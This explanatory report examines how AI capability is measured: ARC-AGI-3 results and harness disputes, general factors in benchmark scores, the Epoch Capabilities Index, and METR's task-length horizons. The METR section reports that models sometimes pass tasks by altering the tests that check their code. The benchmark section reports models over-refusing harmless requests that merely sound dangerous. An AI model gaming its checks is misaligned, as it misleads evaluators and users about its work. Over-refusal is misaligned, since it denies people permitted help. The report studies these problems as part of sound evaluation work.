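Astra did much better at maximum effort than at low effort with the standard harness, but effort made almost no difference with the adapter. The gain in the top row is surprising, because a model that does no hidden reasoning has none to preserve. If "none" means no hidden reasoning, as it appears to, most of that gain must come from a fuller record of the game so far. The adapter was also cheaper, at $18,817 for the 99.9% run against $26,098 for the 62.7% run with the standard harness.

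A draft of OpenAI's announcement gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, and the published version gave 99.9%, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, attributed OpenAI's shifting benchmark figures to "benchmaxxing", the practice of rerunning a test under slightly different conditions in search of the highest score. The table shows that both figures are genuine results at different effort settings. Picking the best of the six settings adds at most about three points, so it can't explain the gap between 62.7% and 99.9%.

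### Which score to compare with a person's

The dispute over harnesses began before Astra. In March, the foundation refused to count results that depended on specially built software, because such software can contain its designers' insights into the games. One harness, built at Duke University, raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and left it at 0% on another. In July, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reported about 99% on the public games with existing models. Their harness had the model write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happened in the game. ARC Prize had not verified the result, and the public games are the easier ones.

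OpenAI complained that month that the official test conditions deprived its model of ordinary memory. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) shows GPT-5.6 Sol completing all six levels of a game in which no leading model had solved any level beyond the first under official conditions. The two settings were retained reasoning, which keeps the model's earlier reasoning available, and compaction, which condenses earlier context. OpenAI reported an overall score of 38.3% for Sol with both settings enabled. That figure is probably not comparable with the official 7.8%, because a tripling fits Sol's 13.3% on the easier public games much better.

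Chollet replied that the test allowed general settings available to every customer, but not harnesses made for the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* treated this as a concession that the official test had disadvantaged OpenAI. Chollet acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if companies use different settings, but thought it acceptable as long as reports state the settings and the cost.

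The argument for using the 62.7% score is that every model faces the same conditions, and those conditions don't make the games impossible. The model receives all the information it needs and may write down whatever it likes. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. Claude Fable 5.2's later score of 81.2% supports this argument by showing that a model can do much better without the adapter than Astra did.

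The people in San Francisco, however, could remember what they had just tried and why, without choosing what to write down after every move. Using the adapter brings a model closer to those conditions and to how customers use it, so the 99.9% is the fairer figure to compare with a person's score. The 62.7% is better for comparing Astra with its rivals. Even with the adapter, the comparison with people is imperfect, because a model may be able to keep a more exact record of past moves than a person can.

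"Humans can solve 100% of the environments" means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The human baseline leaves out everyone who failed to complete a level. An average participant would therefore score below 100%, perhaps far below on the hardest games. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it was better at these games than a typical member of the public.

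The score measures only one kind of efficiency. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains, only moves in the game affect the score, and a model can compute for as long as it likes between them. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, while the foundation paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The score also doesn't account for what a model learned before the test. Chollet's definition requires that adjustment, but nobody outside a company knows how many similar games its model practised on. People also bring experience to the test, in some cases including years of playing video games.

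Claude Opus 5's gains on ARC-AGI-3 carried over only partly to another set of puzzles. Anthropic developed the model after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, and it quadrupled the previous record. Guanghan Ning then tested it on Witness, his own private set of interactive puzzles. Its improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller there, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. The Decoder reports Ning's view that this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. Similar tests of Astra on an independent set of games would help show how far its ability extends.

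### The claim that AGI has arrived

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would one day date the creation of AGI to about that time, and added that "it might be about this model". Business Standard pointed out that OpenAI did not formally claim this in its launch materials.

ARC Prize called Astra a step change in what leading models can do but declined to call it AGI. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Astra has met that standard for closed, rule-bound games, which leave out many human skills, including all physical ones.

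Some people object that sceptics set a harder test whenever AI passes the last one, and the history of the ARC-AGI series gives this objection some support. ARC-AGI-2 appeared a few months after models began to do well on ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-3 followed a year later, and a fourth version is on the way. ARC Prize also admits that it expected efficiency of action to keep distinguishing people from AI even after models learned to finish the games, an expectation that Astra proved wrong within six months.

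The foundation says in its defence that it never promised to stop changing its tests. In its paper on ARC-AGI-3, published months before Astra's result, it described the gap between AI and people as "definitionally a moving target". It says it also warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. This position is consistent, because the foundation has changed its tests but not its definition of AGI. If AGI means the ability to learn any human skill, then failing at simple games is strong evidence that a system lacks it, but succeeding at them leaves most skills untested.

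Still, a sceptic who took the 0.50% score in March as evidence that models could not learn in unfamiliar settings should take the 99.9% score in September as evidence that they sometimes can. Otherwise no result could change the sceptic's mind. The objection would also be weaker if test designers said in advance what result they would accept as showing AGI.

ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation plans to release in the first quarter of 2027, may make the argument harder to settle. Faisal reports that it will involve tasks that require genuinely new ideas. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the aim of earlier versions as "easy for humans, hard for AI". Untrained people can learn a strange game in a few minutes, but few regularly invent something new. If ordinary people can't do well on ARC-AGI-4, a model that failed it would fall short of inventive people but could still match most adults.

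## What many benchmark scores show when analysed together

GPT-6 Astra did well on both research-level mathematics and games without instructions, which have little obvious connection. More generally, a model that beats its rivals on one benchmark usually beats them on others. Several researchers have used tables of scores from many models to measure how strong this pattern is and to ask whether a single general ability explains it.

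### How factor analysis finds a general factor

Scores on different tests rise together for several reasons. Training a larger model, or using more and better data, tends to improve performance on many tasks at once. Different tests also require some of the same skills, such as reading the question and following instructions. Developers can also train a model for many popular benchmarks at the same time.

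The table below gives invented scores for six models.

| Model | Released | Science | Coding | Long documents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| B | 2024 | 20% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| C | 2024 | 30% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| D | 2026 | 80% | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| E | 2026 | 60% | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| F | 2026 | 70% | 60% | 80% | 70% |

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together, from −1 (one rises as the other falls) through 0 (no connection) to 1 (perfect agreement). In this table it is 0.79 for every pair of tests. Factor analysis tries to explain such correlations with a small number of hidden dimensions, called factors. With one factor, the formula is:

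standardised score = loading × general factor + part specific to the test

Standardising puts all the tests on the same scale, and a test's loading measures how strongly its scores follow the general factor. If the formula holds, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. All three correlations are 0.79, so each loading must be √0.79, or about 0.89. The general factor then accounts for 79% of the variation in each test's scores. The other 21% comes from things specific to the test, such as model A's strength in science.

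Sometimes one factor isn't enough to describe the pattern of scores. Scores on two coding tests might correlate much more closely with each other than with scores on a science test, and a second factor could capture that. Researchers then report how much of the common variance, the variation that the tests share, belongs to each factor. If they extract only one factor, it accounts for 100% of the common variance by definition, so the percentage depends partly on how many factors they chose to extract.

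The invented scores also show how a strong general factor can mislead. Among the three models from 2024, and again among the three from 2026, the correlation between any two tests is −0.5, so a model that is better at science tends to be worse at coding. The general factor in the full table comes entirely from the gap between the two generations. Real scores are less extreme, but differences in models' age and size raise the same problem.

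### General factors in three collections of scores

The psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor of intelligence. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) looked for the same pattern in AI. They started with 3,862 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and removed the redundant ones. Among the remaining 591, the average correlation between scores on twelve tests was 0.73.

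According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), Ilić and Gignac expected the tests to divide into abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the account of human cognition that Hendrycks and colleagues later used to define AGI. They could not get a model based on those abilities to fit. Instead, they found one factor that influenced every test, which they named "artificial general ability", and a narrower factor that combined reading and writing with specialised knowledge.

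Kearns then analysed 4,395 models from a later version of the leaderboard. The tests were 19 types of multiple-choice task from BIG-Bench Hard, including logical deduction, spotting sarcasm and tracking objects as they change places. Correlations ranged from 0.11, between a sports task and a puzzle about liars, to 0.93, between two tasks that involve recalling details from a list. Unlike Ilić and Gignac, Kearns did not remove near-copies of models, so the sample probably contains far fewer than 4,395 independent cases.

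Both studies cover open models, most of them now old. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. Artificial Analysis is an independent tester that runs leading commercial models through the same harness. The data include 421 configurations, each a model at one setting, such as high reasoning effort. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

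| Study | Models and tests | Average correlation | Share carried by the largest factor | What tracks that factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | 0.73 | 65.6% of the variance in scores | Model size explains about 25% of its variation |
| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 tasks | 0.64 | 72% of common variance | Model size explains about 47% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | 0.79 | 74.5% of common variance | Release date explains about 50% |

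The shares are not strictly comparable, because the first is a share of total variance and the other two are shares of common variance, but all three studies found a dominant factor. Studies differ more on how many other factors there are. An earlier study by Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors among 29 models, and Maimon and colleagues (2026) found eight among 60. Zhu points out that the count depends as much on the rule for deciding which factors to keep as on the data.

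#### Whether the factor is only size

Kearns argues that the general factor is illusory and mostly a stand-in for a model's size, measured by its number of parameters (the values adjusted during training). When he included size in his analysis and modelled scores as rising along an S-shaped curve, three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance.

Kearns's own results undercut this conclusion. When he used the S-shaped curve but left out size, he got almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so changing the curve was enough to break up the dominant factor. He also ran a simpler and more informative check, subtracting from each score the part that size could predict. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the agreement between tests, but much of it remains among models of equal size.

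#### Release date and economic benchmarks

Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu used release date instead. Release date explains about half of the variation in the general factor. After Zhu removed the part of each score that release date could predict, the factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only 96 configurations, and the data are compatible with anything from a 33-point fall to a 5-point rise. The part that release date predicts still reflects real differences between models, since newer ones come with better data and training methods. But a leaderboard of models released many months apart largely ranks them by age, so a buyer choosing between current models learns more by comparing those released within the same few months.

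Zhu mainly asked whether "economic" benchmarks measure something that exams do not. Four of the twelve benchmarks are in this group, including GDPval, which compares pieces of professional work head to head, and a test of multi-step banking tasks. These four did not form a separate factor. Under the standard rule, a factor counts only if it explains more variation than a factor from random data of the same size would, and only the general factor passed.

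When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks were most closely related to the same one. But that factor is not specific to paid work, because a test of broad factual knowledge, which Zhu had not classed as economic, was more closely related to it than two of the economic benchmarks were.

A second analysis produced a different picture. Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted the models' scores on it from the other eleven:

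1. The plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores.
2. Three factors calculated from the same scores explained 81%.

With the linear methods that predicted best, the improvement was small but too consistent to be chance. With decision-tree methods, three factors did worse than the average. Both analyses can be right, because a second factor may be too weak to meet the standard rule and still improve predictions a little.

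This result shows that a single average misses some real differences between models. Even with three factors, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was among the models that did much worse on GDPval than predicted. The result does not show that economic benchmarks measure a special ability, because three factors also did better at predicting the eight other benchmarks, and whenever one economic benchmark was hidden, the other three were still among the predictors. A stricter test would hide all four at once, which Zhu did not do.

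### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one dimension captures most of the differences between models, it can also serve as a measuring scale. But few models have been tested on the same benchmarks. Testers seldom run old models on new benchmarks, and new models would all score near 100% on old ones. *A Rosetta stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking benchmarks through the models they have in common. If some models have been tested on benchmarks A and B, and others on B and C, the results on B make it possible to compare A with C. Zhu notes that the paper linked 38 benchmarks and 179 models this way. Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

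The method gives each model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve as its capability increases. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores.

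On this index, GPT-5 has a capability of 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.1, both invented for this example:

- GPT-5 should score 1 / (1 + exp(−0.1 × 5)), or 62%.
- Astra should score 1 / (1 + exp(−0.1 × 22)), or 90%.
- A future model at 184 should score 1 / (1 + exp(−0.1 × 39)), or 98%.

The first 17-point gain on the index therefore raises the benchmark score by 28 percentage points, and the second raises it by only 8. As a result, the index can keep rising while individual benchmarks saturate.

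The same curve makes the index less certain when models score near the top of the available tests. On the invented benchmark, a rise from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.4 points of capability, but a rise from 98% to 99% corresponds to 7 points. At that level, a few faulty questions could shift the estimate by as much as several months of progress. The index needs a steady supply of hard benchmarks to avoid this.

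Its numbers also have no natural zero. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, so we can't use the numbers to say that Astra is "11% more capable" than GPT-5. The formula contains no human baseline, and no particular value corresponds to AGI.

Progress on the index has been faster since 2024. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, a gain of 16.5 points in 21 months. Over the next 21 months it rose by almost 25 points, to Astra's 167. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* places the change around April 2024 and estimates that growth was roughly 90% faster afterwards, at about 15 points a year. In September 2026, Epoch put the rate over the previous two years at 14 points a year, so the pace had stayed fairly steady since the change. Some forecasters extend this trend to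 predict when AGI will arrive, which assumes the index will keep tracking the abilities that matter.

### Whether the tests measure separate abilities

A general factor could also appear because tests with different names measure much the same thing. To check this, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Seventeen benchmarks tested capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 tested safety, including bias and the refusal of harmful requests. The researchers dropped eight benchmarks that were saturated or had formatting problems, and compared how the other 48 ranked the models.

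Results from two reasoning tests often agreed no more closely than results from a reasoning test and a knowledge test, although they should if reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities. Desai and colleagues also tried to predict which questions each model would answer correctly. Assuming two separate abilities improved the predictions no more for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test than for two reasoning tests. A table that lists reasoning and knowledge in separate columns may therefore contain less independent evidence than it appears to.

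Some tests seem to measure something other than what their names suggest. In one item from BBQ, a test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the question is which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Model rankings on BBQ's accuracy score agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning tests than with rankings on other bias tests.

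The scoring method mattered too. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. The formats were multiple choice, free answers that had to match a key, and free answers judged by another AI model. Small differences in procedure could also reorder the models. On four tests whose free answers had to match a key, the rankings barely resembled those from an earlier project that had shown the models some examples first.

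Shared methods could therefore account for part of the general factor, and they are common. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 81% scored at least some answers by exact match and 43% reused data from earlier benchmarks. Scores on two tests that draw on the same questions will tend to correlate, whatever the tests measure.

The review also shows that many benchmarks lack an agreed definition of what they are meant to measure. About 78% came with a definition of the ability being tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the benchmarks came with any evidence that they measured that ability. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out many benchmarks that companies have published themselves.

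Tests of agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, have their own problems. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks in one benchmark. Many such tests also rely on people or AI models to judge the results, and simple agreement rates can hide disagreement between judges. Two judges who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time, so researchers should correct for chance. In Caban's sample of 55 papers, 26 reported no such correction. He chose the papers by hand, so the proportion in the whole field may differ.

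### Whether a general factor means general ability

The general factor is evidence against one sceptical view, that developers raise scores one test at a time by training on each. If that were all, a model's results on eleven tests would be little help in predicting its result on a twelfth. In Zhu's data, the average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation on economic benchmarks. However, a developer that trained for all the popular benchmarks at once could produce the same pattern. Results on tests that nobody had prepared for would help to distinguish the two explanations. Claude Opus 5's gains on ARC-AGI-3 carried over only partly to one such test, Guanghan Ning's private puzzles.

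Even if the factor reflects real ability, it describes only the differences between models, so it doesn't measure how good they are. If every score in the invented table were 20 points lower, the correlations would be the same, although the models would be much worse. Models can therefore show a strong general factor and still perform poorly on every test.

A task that all models fail has no effect on the general factor. Suppose the invented table had a fourth column, for clearing a dinner table, and all six models scored zero. The column could not correlate with anything because its scores would not vary, so the general factor would look as strong as before. In a real assessment, by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new memories, so including that test could not have weakened a general factor that separated the two models.

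The three studies also used a narrow range of tests. All of Kearns's tasks were multiple choice, and Desai and colleagues used only tasks that a model completes in a single reply. Zhu left the one benchmark with images out of the main analysis because too few models had been tested on it. None of the studies included a robot.

New kinds of test may not follow the old pattern. Desai and colleagues found that models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at accepting harmless ones that merely sounded dangerous. Rankings on privacy tests had a strong negative correlation with rankings on capability tests. These results show that a model can score higher on the general factor while getting worse at something its users care about. However, they partly reflect how developers want a model to behave, so they don't show that a new test of skill would break the pattern.

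The factor in AI scores also need not resemble the one Spearman described. It may partly reflect models' release dates and parameter counts, which have no human counterpart. Ilić and Gignac did not recover the human abilities of Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which suggests that models' abilities group differently, although twelve tests may have been too few to separate them. This weakens the inference from tested abilities to untested ones. Exams for people can rely on that inference, but a model's position on the general factor doesn't show that it can do a task outside the tests, so testers have to try it on that task. The finding doesn't refute the definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires a system to have certain abilities, however they correlate.

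## How long a task AI systems can complete

The Epoch Capabilities Index places models on a scale with no human baseline. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, instead measures tasks by how long they take people. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The best models' time horizon on programming tasks grew from about two seconds in 2019 to about a working week by late 2026. The growth is well established, but the latest estimates are rough. Horizons are also much shorter when the work is messier or the required success rate is higher.

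### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes a person about nine minutes, and making a financial program run much faster takes about eight hours. The measurement has four steps:

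1. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and METR records how long the successful attempts take. The length of a task is the geometric mean of those times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4), or two hours.
2. An AI agent attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. A computer fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results, which shows how success falls as the logarithm of task length rises.
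4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the same form as the one behind Epoch's index, with the logarithms of horizon and task length in place of capability and difficulty:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ln horizon − ln length)))

Epoch works out the difficulty of a benchmark from the models' own scores, while METR takes the difficulty of a task from human times.

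The horizon measures task length by how long people take, not by how long a model can work by itself. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success on a particular task of that length can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

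The result depends on whose time METR measures. Its testers were professionals with about five years' experience on average, but they had never seen the projects. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real tasks from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A two-hour task for a contractor might therefore take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire could finish in two hours.

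The human times have other weaknesses. Only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and the failures don't count towards a task's length. For 21 tasks, researchers estimated the time instead of measuring it. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the human sample is very small and biased towards METR's peers. These problems make any single horizon uncertain, but they matter less for the trend. If every task took half as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same.

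### The trend and competing doubling times

The table has one value from Kwa and colleagues, three from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and three from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which used METR's data file as of October 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
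| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |

GPT-5's estimated time horizon is higher than the earlier 2 hours 17 minutes because METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the new set, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error.

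Estimates of the doubling time vary with the period:

| Source | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days |
| Greenblatt | 2024 | 185 days |
| Greenblatt | 2025 | 135 days |
| *METR Time Horizons* | After the January 2026 update | About 110 days |

The middle two rows come from Greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. The last row converts a growth rate of about ten times a year, from the online post *METR Time Horizons*, into a doubling time in days. The difference between the estimates compounds quickly, since a doubling every 207 days multiplies the horizon by only 3.4 in a year, compared with about ten for the last row.

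Growth has probably sped up, but estimates for short periods rest on few models. For 2024, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 143 days, while Greenblatt estimated 185. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When Kwa and colleagues applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, they got a doubling time of about 70 days. They suspect that this is too short because the benchmark's time estimates were too low for the easiest tasks, which made the weaker, older models look worse than they were and the later improvement look steeper.

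### Why values above 16 hours are unreliable

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few failures from which to estimate its limit. Lee reports that METR's margin of error for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026.

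In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus responded to alarm about the Mythos result by arguing that the tasks look exhausted only at a 50% success rate. He is right that a stricter standard leaves more room, since Mythos's horizon at an 80% success rate was about four hours, well within the range of the tasks.

Cheating creates another problem. A model can sometimes pass without doing the work, for example by changing the test that checks its code. METR looks for such runs with software and by hand, and several people review the suspicious ones before settling the scores. Suppose that on eight-hour tasks a model succeeds honestly in four runs out of ten, cheats in three and fails in three. There are three ways to score it:

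- If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 40% of the time.
- If the testers discard the runs with cheating, it succeeds in four of seven, or 57%.
- If cheating counts as success, it succeeds 70% of the time.

An eight-hour task is therefore beyond the model's 50% horizon under the first rule but within it under the other two. The first rule best reflects what an employer would get, though it may understate the ability of a model that could have done the task honestly.

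METR has also tried a measure in dollars, the "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value on smaller budgets and the person on larger ones. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, and the two best made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. The estimate of human spending is very uncertain, and one contest can't show how agents would compare with people on other research.

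*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's next big update, published on 20 November. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, so the faster trend had continued.

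Models did worse on the tasks that called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems because a computer can check the answers, but they have no comparable way to check whether a research idea is good.

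### From 50% to 99% reliability

Even on programming tasks, a 50% success rate is too low for much practical work. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that on METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Those two values determine the slope of the curve relating success rate to task length, and the slope gives a horizon for any other success rate.

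The calculation is easier with odds, the ratio of successes to failures. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and 99% means 99 to 1. The formula for the curve becomes:

ln(odds) = slope × ln(50% horizon / length)

1. At 80%, ln 4 = slope × ln(289 / 27). The slope is therefore 1.386 / 2.371, or 0.585.
2. At 99%, ln 99 = 0.585 × ln(289 / length). This gives ln(289 / length) = 4.595 / 0.585, or about 7.86.
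3. The 99% horizon is 289 / e^7.86, or about 0.11 minutes, which is just under seven seconds.

Small changes in the inputs greatly change the estimated 99% horizon. Taken literally, the earlier estimates imply that a model that finishes half of all five-hour tasks could not be relied on for a ten-second one. METR's newer estimates for the same model are 4.9 hours for the 50% horizon and 49 minutes for the 80% horizon, which by the same method give a 99% horizon of about 46 seconds. The 80% estimate has a margin of error from 21 to 105 minutes. If the 50% horizon stays at 4.9 hours, that range gives 99% horizons from about three seconds to almost ten minutes.

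The curve was fitted mainly to longer tasks, so it may also be wrong for tasks as short as seven seconds. Kwa and colleagues saw success rates jump between tasks of over a minute and tasks of under a minute, which came from a different collection. Faulty tasks also matter more at a 99% threshold, because no model could reach it if 2% of the tasks were impossible. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

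The gap between 50% and 80% reliability is better supported because METR has data at both levels. In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost the same rate as the 50% horizon, so reliability was improving too. Marcus therefore goes too far when he writes that a 50% graph doesn't address reliable performance "at all". But between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon rose by only four minutes. The margins of error are so wide that this difference could be noise.

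### "Where's my ten minute AGI?"

In May 2025, Ho (2025) asked in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* why so little work had been automated when the best models had a horizon of about an hour. If models could do hour-long tasks, they should already have taken over ten-minute ones. Yet people still wrote their own emails, most of which take less than an hour.

Ho doubted that the main reason was that people had not learned to use the tools. In a survey he cited, 58% of the workers who never deliberately used AI said the tools weren't helpful, required or used for their work, and only 14% said they didn't understand them. He called this evidence weak and looked for explanations in what the models could do.

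Ho's first explanation is that horizons measured on software are a poor guide to other work. The second is reliability. The horizon of the best model in METR's paper fell from an hour to about 15 minutes at 80% success, and Ho's extrapolation put it below one minute at 99%. METR's human testers also completed only about half of the hour-long tasks, but Ho argues that many of them lacked the right expertise, got bored or gave up early because the pay scheme rewarded moving on. An employee doing a familiar job would probably succeed more often.

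Ho's third explanation is that models lack context. A model can write a polite email in seconds, but a reply about a project may depend on an in-person conversation and on what the sender wants from the project. Giving a model access to a calendar is easy, but recording people's conversations for it to refer to raises privacy and security problems. Cutting a long job into ten-minute pieces doesn't remove the need for context, because each piece depends on what happened in the others.

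METR's tasks avoid most of these difficulties because they are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite standard of success. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as an environment that changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but their performance improved at similar rates on both.

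Thomas Kwa made a similar prediction in reply to Ho's essay. He expected economically valuable tasks to be harder than benchmark tasks by a constant factor, with AI performance improving about as fast on both. Another commenter expected slower improvement on the economically valuable tasks. If Kwa is right, a tenfold gap delays automation by a little over three doublings, or about a year at the recent pace. With slower improvement, the delay would grow as benchmark performance rises.

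### Other kinds of task

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measurement to other fields, including self-driving and operating a computer. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. Many of these fields had weaker data than software, and METR had to adapt its method to less detailed results. In an early comment on this work, Kwa said the rate of growth also varied significantly.

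Ho's example from computer use is OSWorld, a set of simple tasks in ordinary computer programs. People scored about 73% and typically took 112 seconds per task. The best AI systems in spring 2025 scored a little over 40%, so their 50% horizon on these tasks was probably under two minutes, compared with about an hour for programming. Ho expected OSWorld scores to rise quickly, so the example shows how much horizons can differ between kinds of task but is weak evidence about current models. By contrast, he cites an estimate that chess programs already had horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s, which would not have helped anyone predict when computers would write software.

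An AI system's success rate matters as much as the length of the tasks it can complete. A self-driving car that safely completes half of its hour-long journeys has a 50% time horizon of one hour, but it would be too dangerous to use. A programmer, by contrast, can run an agent several times and keep the best result if the results are quick to check.

### Automatic scores and usable work

A program that passes its tests may still be unfit to use. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when software checked it. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a summary of METR's research, reports that project maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because the code was poor or didn't follow the project's conventions. If they rejected half at every task length, even a model that passed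 every test would produce usable work only 50% of the time. Maintainers also reject some human work, so part of that rejection rate isn't specific to AI.

Records of work inside AI companies allow a more direct comparison. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed its researchers' tasks without help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
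| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula gives a rough horizon for each month if we use the middle of each band as its task length. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. Two points are too few to check the shape of the curve, and the 80% values lie outside the range of the data, but the calculation suggests that agents improved much more on long tasks than in reliability on short ones.

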